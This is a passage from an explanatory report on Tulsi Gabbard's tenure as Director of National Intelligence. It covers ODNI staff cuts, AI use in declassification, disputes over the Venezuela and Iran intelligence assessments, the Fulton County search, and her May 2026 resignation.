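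The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a forecast published every four years. ODNI said that a draft of the 2025 edition violated professional standards and pushed a political agenda contrary to Trump's national security priorities, but it gave no example of a violated standard. A sound forecast can conflict with a president's priorities, and warning of such conflicts is part of a forecaster's job. ODNI described the External Research Council's members as partisans whom the NIC's former leaders had brought in in late 2024. Gabbard had already dismissed those leaders.

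### How large the cuts were

ODNI (2025) promised in its press release to cut the office by "over 40%" by the end of September, while the fact sheet said "nearly 50%." Neither figure matches the headcount that a senior ODNI official gave reporters. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported nearly 2,000 employees in February, about 1,500 in mid-August and about 1,300 after the reorganization, a cut of about 35%. With NOTUS's baseline of 1,850, the cut is about 30%. ODNI may also have been counting vacant posts or contractors.

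Gabbard may have come close to halving ODNI's staff after all. The best clue is a statement by Bill Pulte, who became acting DNI after her. On July 28, 2026, he announced a fifth round of dismissals and said that staff had fallen by about 30% in a matter of weeks. He did not disclose how many people this round affected, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts as he nears the end* (Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy, 2026) estimated that a 30% cut could mean more than 300 staff. If so, ODNI had somewhat more than 1,000 people when Pulte's cuts began. By November, Jay Clayton, the next confirmed DNI, was asking some former employees to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

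The claim to save $700 million a year is harder to check. The four itemized savings total $86 million, about 12% of that amount. If the other $614 million came only from cutting 700 jobs, each job would have cost about $877,000 a year, so most of it would have to come from contracts, buildings or other items ODNI did not list. The claimed saving is also larger than the $679 million that Congress authorized for the public part of the DNI's main account for fiscal 2026. The account also has a classified part, so the claim is possible, but nobody outside the government can verify it.

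Congress favored a smaller office. In the December 2025 law, it abolished another ODNI unit, the Office of Engagement, and ended the DNI's power to create new intelligence centers. It also gave Gabbard 120 days to report how many people ODNI needed, almost three months after the staff she dismissed in August had left.

### Borders, terrorism and drug trafficking

Gabbard also changed what the remaining staff worked on. The DNI presents Congress with the Annual Threat Assessment, a public report on dangers to the United States. The March 2025 assessment opened with drug cartels and other criminal and terrorist groups, ahead of China and Russia. The month before, the State Department had designated eight Latin American cartels and gangs as terrorist organizations, which made them a natural subject for ODNI's National Counterterrorism Center.

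According to the fact sheet, that center was building ways to exchange more information with federal, state and local police "to secure our borders and communities." Gabbard also told the intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, to invest in near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

Congress supported the new emphasis on drugs and asked for a plan to work more closely with Mexico against trafficking. The Senate committee was warier of domestic work, and its 2026 bill would limit the counterterrorism center to international terrorism and state that the DNI has no police or subpoena powers.

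A 2024 law required a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the group still did not exist, and the agencies had not answered repeated inquiries, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### Artificial intelligence

Gabbard explained her approach to AI on June 10, 2025, at a Washington conference held by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing to intelligence agencies. In ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025), she said that the government was not good at building technology and should buy it wherever possible, so that staff could concentrate on work only they could do. She also wanted ODNI to buy tools for all 18 organizations, to save money where several needed the same thing.

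Gabbard said that an AI chatbot was already in use across the intelligence community. She called staff's ability to use AI applications in top-secret clouds a "game changer". These clouds are separate computer systems for highly classified data, where analysts can use commercial software without moving secrets onto a public network. She did not say when staff began using the chatbot or the cloud applications, and both may predate her tenure.

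Her main example was the files on the assassinations of President John F. Kennedy and his brother Robert. She said ODNI had released tens of thousands of documents far faster than before because AI tools had screened pages that people used to read one by one. The tools looked for classified material and details that might be sensitive for living relatives. The release was fast, but the Kennedy files were poorly screened overall. Those released in March 2025 exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many still alive. Gabbard did not say whether AI had checked those pages.

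She also said that 10,000 hours of media content, which used to take eight people 48 hours to comb through, now took one person an hour. Even working without a break, each of the eight would have had to cover 26 hours of recordings every hour, so they must have been sampling, searching transcripts or skimming. The new method is therefore a faster search, not a replacement for full viewing. It may still be very useful, but that depends on how much it misses and how often it flags the wrong thing, and Gabbard gave no error rate for either method.

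Congress asked for that kind of evidence six months later in the December 2025 law, which required each agency to track and evaluate the performance of its AI. The intelligence committees said this should include tests in real-world conditions, records of where training data came from, and rules for when to retrain or retire a system. The law also adopted Gabbard's idea of sharing tools by requiring the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse.

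ODNI's work on AI and other technology produced more rules than tools. By August 2025 Gabbard had issued guidance on buying commercial technology faster, and ODNI later updated its analytic standards to cover the use of AI in intelligence reports. ODNI also made it easier for intelligence agencies and the military to accept each other's security approvals for technology. *Transparency*, ODNI's list of its achievements, names no AI tool that ODNI bought for all 18 intelligence organizations. In 2026 the Senate committee still wanted guidance on AI agents, which act with less human direction, and a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence. But it endorsed using AI for declassification, which Gabbard had promoted, and encouraged the CIA to use it to declassify Senate records from the 1970s faster.

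### The Director's Initiatives Group

The Director's Initiatives Group, which Gabbard set up in April 2025, was behind the Kennedy releases. At the AWS conference, she compared it to a military "future ops" team, free from daily tasks to work on innovation. But her original announcement, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community* (2025), presented it as a way to end the "weaponization" of government against Americans. The group also looked for spending cuts.

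ODNI kept the number and names of the task force's members secret. Warner suspected a "witch hunt" against officers the group considered disloyal to Trump, but cited no specific evidence. In December Congress gave Gabbard 30 days to provide details of the group's staff and funding. Her office missed the deadline for a report on the group, and in February 2026 she said she had wound it down, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026).

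Gabbard said the group had always been temporary. Two sources told Reuters that mistakes had contributed to the decision to close it, including wrongly linking a federal security worker to the pipe bombs left outside both parties' headquarters the day before the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot. ODNI denied any mistake and said it had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation.

### The 2016 Russia assessment and the revoked clearances

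In July 2025 Gabbard released documents that she said proved a "treasonous conspiracy" by Obama. She alleged that he had directed officials to concoct the January 2017 assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win.

The first documents show that officials concluded in 2016 that Russia had not changed the result by hacking election systems. This is consistent with the 2017 assessment, which concerned leaked emails and propaganda and did not claim that Russia had altered votes. Obama's office made the same point in its reply and called the allegations ridiculous.

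A House Republican report that Gabbard released days later gave her better support. It argued that the evidence was too weak to support the judgment that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Trump. A CIA review in 2025 also criticized the rushed drafting and the high confidence that the CIA and FBI had placed in that judgment. But the review did not overturn the assessment, which a bipartisan Senate investigation had endorsed in 2018. Special Counsel Robert Mueller also indicted 25 Russians. The documents justify debate about how analysts reached one conclusion, but they do not show that Obama ordered them to reach a false one.

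On August 19, the day before she announced ODNI 2.0, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. ODNI says many of them had ties to the 2017 assessment. In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, she accused them of politicizing intelligence, leaking it "and/or" deliberately violating professional standards. It is unclear from that wording which accusation applies to which official.

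One of Reuters' sources said the list had exposed a CIA officer working undercover abroad. ODNI denied this on the grounds that the list did not include anyone's agency. That is a weak defense, since the announcement described the people on the list as intelligence professionals.

### The COVID-19 documents

On June 18, 2026, the day before she left office, Gabbard released 67 documents on the origins of COVID-19. She said they showed that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had funded the research in Wuhan that "sparked COVID," manipulated intelligence assessments to hide it and lied to Congress.

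In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) checked these claims against the documents. US funding for coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology was already well known, but none of the documents identifies a US-funded virus that became the pandemic virus.

On the second claim, the documents show something closer to the opposite of what Gabbard alleged. Fauci received an intelligence briefing in June 2021 and recommended scientists to consult, but an official then questioned whether analysts should take such advice from a policymaker. Others considered Fauci as an outside reviewer and rejected the idea because of the apparent conflict of interest.

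The charge that Fauci lied rests on his answer to a 2024 question about contacts with intelligence agencies over viral research. He said "not to my knowledge about COVID," then added that the agencies had briefed him about possible laboratory activity.

The most important document in the release was a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It found that the Wuhan institute had all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. But its analysts gave "equal weight" to three explanations: a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural one, and natural spread from animals. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* said the report appeared to be one that James Erdman, a CIA whistleblower, had accused the intelligence community of leaving out of its public assessments. Erdman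 also alleged retaliation against analysts, but acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. U.S. Right to Know, which had sued for records on a possible lab leak, also found that Gabbard's press release went further than the documents.

The collection was less substantial than its size suggested. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists the agenda of one February 2020 meeting twice, includes published scientific papers, and dates one email July 26, 2026, more than a month after the release. The release was only partly Gabbard's initiative, because the December 2025 law had required a declassification review of COVID-19 intelligence and set a deadline that expired two days earlier.

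The bill that the Senate committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026 would require the DNI to notify the congressional intelligence committees and the National Archives after declassifying or downgrading properly classified information. Each intelligence agency would have to do the same when it declassifies something because the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for secrecy. The committee said it had historically not received timely notice when agency heads declassified material about intelligence sources and methods.

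## Iran, Venezuela, election inquiries and the 2026 resignation

### Venezuela and Tren de Aragua

The files Gabbard declassified mostly supported Trump's complaints about earlier administrations, but intelligence the agencies produced during his presidency caused her more problems. The first dispute was over Tren de Aragua, a gang that formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and spread abroad as Venezuelans emigrated.

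On March 15, 2025, Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport suspected members of the gang Tren de Aragua. This 18th-century law lets a president remove citizens of an enemy country during a war or an invasion by a foreign government. Presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. Because the law requires a foreign government's involvement, Trump asserted in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

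The NIC had already concluded that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, had asked for an assessment in late January, and the council delivered it in late February. The New York Times reported its contents on March 20. Four days later Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, told the council to rethink it. Kent argued that flooding the United States with migrants and gang members was the act of a hostile nation, even if Venezuela's government was not directing the gang. Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025) noted that Kent was conceding that the council might be right on the point that mattered most to Trump's proclamation. On April 3 Kent asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or Trump, according to emails that Savage, Barnes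 and Haberman described in The New York Times.

The new version, dated April 7, kept the old conclusion. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) described a gang of small, loosely organized cells that was very unlikely to be coordinating migrant smuggling on a large scale. The council judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Venezuelan forces had fought the gang periodically since at least 2016, and directing it would probably have required contacts and payments that US agencies would have picked up. But the council said some officials might work with the gang for money.

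The FBI agreed with the main judgment but dissented in part, believing that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members reach the United States and used them as proxies. Most of the other agencies doubted the reports behind this view. Some of the reports came from detained migrants, who could hope for lighter punishment if they offered useful information.

Gabbard publicly took a position closer to Trump's. When The Washington Post reported the April findings, she said that leakers had "twisted and manipulated" them to convey the opposite. She also said that ODNI fully supported the assessment that the gang was acting with the Maduro regime's backing. On May 5, ODNI released a redacted copy of the memo in response to a public records request. The memo confirmed the Post's report, according to FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument* (2025).

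An ODNI official gave FactCheck.org a more serious defense, arguing that the FBI knew the gang best because it investigated members inside the United States, and that Venezuela was sheltering the gang much as the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda. A DNI is entitled to find a dissent more persuasive than the majority view, but Gabbard attributed the support to the regime as a whole, while the FBI's dissent was about "some" officials.

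On May 13, eight days after the memo came out, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience. Her office said that they opposed Trump but offered no examples (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*). ODNI also cited whistleblowers who accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda (Colorado Politics, 2025, *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*).

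Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, gave Gabbard a week to produce evidence of bias. In his *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC* (2025), he also wrote that she had answered none of the four letters he had sent her since she took office. He said in a separate statement that, without evidence, intelligence staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on producing analysis that suited the president.

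The case that the dismissals were improper rests on their timing and on Kent's emails, because new administrations often replace senior officials. In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, offers an innocent explanation for the first email: the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had interviewed more migrants since February, and Kent may have wanted analysts to consider what those migrants said. Policymakers often ask analysts to take a second look, but pressing them for a particular answer is politicization.

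The April 3 email is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation, because Kent gave protecting Gabbard and Trump as his reason. ODNI called the Times report on the emails false. Warner (2025), in *Senate Intel Vice Chairman on Trump Administration Attempt to Politicize Intelligence*, called Kent's request a "blatant attempt to politicize national security." The emails do not show what Gabbard had told Kent to do. But she dismissed the council's leaders after it had twice reached an unwelcome conclusion, and she gave the public no other example of their supposed bias.

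She also moved the council and the staff who prepare the president's daily intelligence briefing from CIA offices to ODNI's. ODNI was already responsible for the briefing, but the move gave her more direct control over it.

In May 2025 three federal district judges, one of them a Trump appointee, ruled against the administration's use of the Alien Enemies Act. They held that the gang's activities did not amount to an invasion or incursion under the law, whoever was directing them.

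### Iran's nuclear program, 2025

Iran was a longer dispute, and Gabbard's public statements shifted over the course of a year.

| Date | Gabbard's position |
|---|---|
| March 25, 2025 | Iran is not building a nuclear weapon |
| June 2025, before the US strikes | Iran could produce one within weeks to months |
| June 2025, after the US strikes | The strikes destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities |
| March 18, 2026, in writing | Iran has made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability |
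| March 18, 2026, aloud | Before the new war, Iran was trying to recover from severe damage |

The first two statements can both be true, because a country can have the material and knowledge to make a bomb quickly without having decided to make one. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (2025), Gabbard told the Senate that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She warned that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was at its highest level ever and was "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons." Her June estimate applied only if Iran decided to finish assembling a weapon.

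Gabbard's March and June statements differ in emphasis. In March she gave no estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. By June her main point was that Iran could build one quickly, which was a stronger argument for bombing the country than the fact that it had not decided to.

In between, Trump had publicly contradicted her. When reporters reminded him in June that Gabbard had testified that Iran was not building a weapon, he answered, "She's wrong," according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence*. Gabbard said that she and Trump agreed and that the media had taken her testimony out of context. She had a point about the stockpile, which her original testimony had mentioned, but Trump himself had treated the testimony as a disagreement.

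US forces then struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency appeared to undercut Trump's account of the damage, according to Defense One (2026). Gabbard responded that new intelligence confirmed the facilities had been destroyed, and that Iran would probably need years to rebuild all three. Early damage assessments are often wrong, and later information may well have justified her answer. But she did not address what had happened to the uranium she had warned about in March.

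### The 2026 war and the missing passage

On February 28, 2026, the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran again. Trump told congressional leaders on March 4 that without the attack, Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. A day earlier, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had said his inspectors had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb," TIME (2026) reported.

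Kent, who by then ran the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March over the war. A year earlier he had tried to protect Trump from an inconvenient assessment. He wrote when he resigned that Iran had posed "no imminent threat" and that Trump had gone to war under pressure from Israel. Gabbard responded without mentioning him. She said Trump had concluded that Iran did pose an imminent threat, but did not say whether the intelligence agencies agreed.

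Gabbard gave the agencies' view in the testimony she submitted for the Senate's annual threats hearing on March 18. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives the prepared text, which says that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program, that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild its enrichment capability, and that cement now blocked the entrances to the underground sites. Her account of the strikes agreed with Trump's, but the statement that Iran had not tried to rebuild undermined his case for the new war.

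Gabbard did not read that passage aloud. According to the transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said instead that before the war Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure and was still refusing to meet its obligations to international inspectors.

When Warner asked about the change, Gabbard said she had skipped some portions because "time was running long." He accused her of leaving out "the parts that contradict the president." Her explanation is weak, because replacing the passage of about 70 words with one of about 45 saved perhaps ten seconds, and she added remarks on Ethiopia, Eritrea and Sudan that were not in the prepared text.

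The two passages could both be true, since Iran could have been repairing other parts of its nuclear infrastructure without working on enrichment. But someone who heard only the spoken version would have gotten nearly the opposite impression of what Iran was doing.

However, ODNI published the prepared text the same day, so Gabbard did not suppress the finding. Democratic senators pressed her on the difference throughout the hearing, according to Jewish Insider (2026). Zeale reported that she testified under oath that the agencies had seen no effort to rebuild.

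Gabbard would not tell lawmakers whether the threat had been imminent. She said that judgment was "not the intelligence community's responsibility" and that only the president could make it. Presidents cite imminent threats to justify using force without a vote in Congress.

Her answer was partly right. A DNI does not decide whether to go to war, and one who publicly argues for or against it is no longer a neutral adviser. But estimating how soon an adversary could strike, and whether it intends to, is ordinary intelligence work. Gabbard had done it herself in June 2025, when she estimated that Iran was weeks to months from a bomb. At the March hearing, she said that Iran could begin to develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile before 2035 if it tried. She could have given the same kind of estimate for the nuclear threat and let Trump decide whether to call it "imminent."

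She also avoided questions about whether the agencies had warned the White House of the war's likely consequences, including Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's national intelligence director* (Kinnard, Weissert and Klepper, 2026). This refusal is easier to defend because advice to a president is often secret.

At the House hearing the next day, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked Gabbard whether she stood by her 2025 testimony that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She replied that "context matters" and that she stood by the intelligence community's assessment, ABC News reported. At both hearings Gabbard, a longtime opponent of regime change wars, said that her testimony did not represent her personal views, which spared her from endorsing or criticizing this war.

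### The Fulton County search

In January 2026, Gabbard was briefly present when FBI agents searched the election office in Fulton County, Georgia, and seized ballots from the 2020 presidential election. Trump has long claimed that he won that election, in which Gabbard had endorsed his opponent, Joe Biden.

Democrats objected that the head of the intelligence agencies should not have been at a domestic criminal search. Kinnard and colleagues noted that Congress had created her office to deal with foreign espionage, not state elections. Gabbard replied that Trump had asked her to go and that she had "broad statutory authority" over election security and counterintelligence. Trump said Attorney General Pam Bondi had insisted that she go. Both accounts could be true if Bondi had pressed Trump to send her.

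The DNI does have the authority she cited, but it covers intelligence. The office coordinates what the agencies know about foreign attempts to interfere in US elections, so evidence of foreign tampering in Georgia would have concerned it. That does not mean she needed to be at the search, since FBI agents could have collected the ballots and passed on anything relevant. Her argument was also hard to reconcile with ODNI 2.0, under which she had cut back the center responsible for tracking foreign influence.

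### The Signal chat and the whistleblower complaint

In March 2025 Gabbard and other senior officials discussed planned strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat. The national security adviser, Mike Waltz, had accidentally added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to the chat. Gabbard told Congress that adding him was a mistake but that nobody had shared classified information there.

A second dispute over secrecy became public in February 2026, with reports that an intelligence whistleblower had accused Gabbard of withholding intelligence for political reasons. The intelligence reportedly concerned a call in which two people linked to foreign intelligence mentioned Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Critics also alleged that she had stonewalled the complaint, and some Democrats called for her resignation. Her office dismissed the complaint as baseless and politically motivated.

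There may be good reasons to limit who sees a report of foreigners talking about a president's relative. Such talk can be gossip or deliberate disinformation, and sharing it widely could harm someone unfairly. Without the underlying intelligence, the public cannot tell whether Gabbard was being careful or protecting Trump's family. But the case exposed a gap in the whistleblower hotline to the DNI that she had promised at her confirmation hearing, since it is of little use to someone whose complaint is about the DNI.

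### The resignation

On May 22, 2026, Gabbard posted her resignation letter on X. She wrote that her husband, Abraham Williams, had an "extremely rare form of bone cancer" and that she had to leave public service to support him. She gave June 30 as her last day.

Her position had been weak for some time. In March Trump had called her "softer" than he was on Iran. Axios reported that he nearly fired her in April, but Roger Stone, a longtime adviser and a friend of both, talked him out of it. Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump and a frequent critic of Gabbard, broke the news of the resignation.

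ODNI was also in a months-long feud with the CIA, one of the agencies Gabbard was supposed to lead. In May a CIA insider who had worked in her Director's Initiatives Group told a Senate committee that the CIA had obstructed ODNI's inquiries into the Kennedy assassination, the origins of COVID-19, and Havana syndrome (unexplained illnesses reported by American officials). The CIA denied it. If the testimony was accurate, the DNI's legal authority had not been enough to make the CIA hand over records.

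News reports disagreed about whether she left by choice. Some cited sources who said she had no choice, while others said nobody had forced her out but she had lost influence over the preceding months. Williams's diagnosis is a sufficient reason to resign and explains the timing. The reported near-dismissal in April suggests that she might not have kept the job much longer anyway, but it does not show that anyone forced her to resign in May.

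Trump first announced that Aaron Lukas, Gabbard's principal deputy, would become acting DNI. On June 2 he instead chose Bill Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Her departure date also moved up from June 30 to June 19. Pulte ran the office until August, when Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took over as the confirmed DNI.
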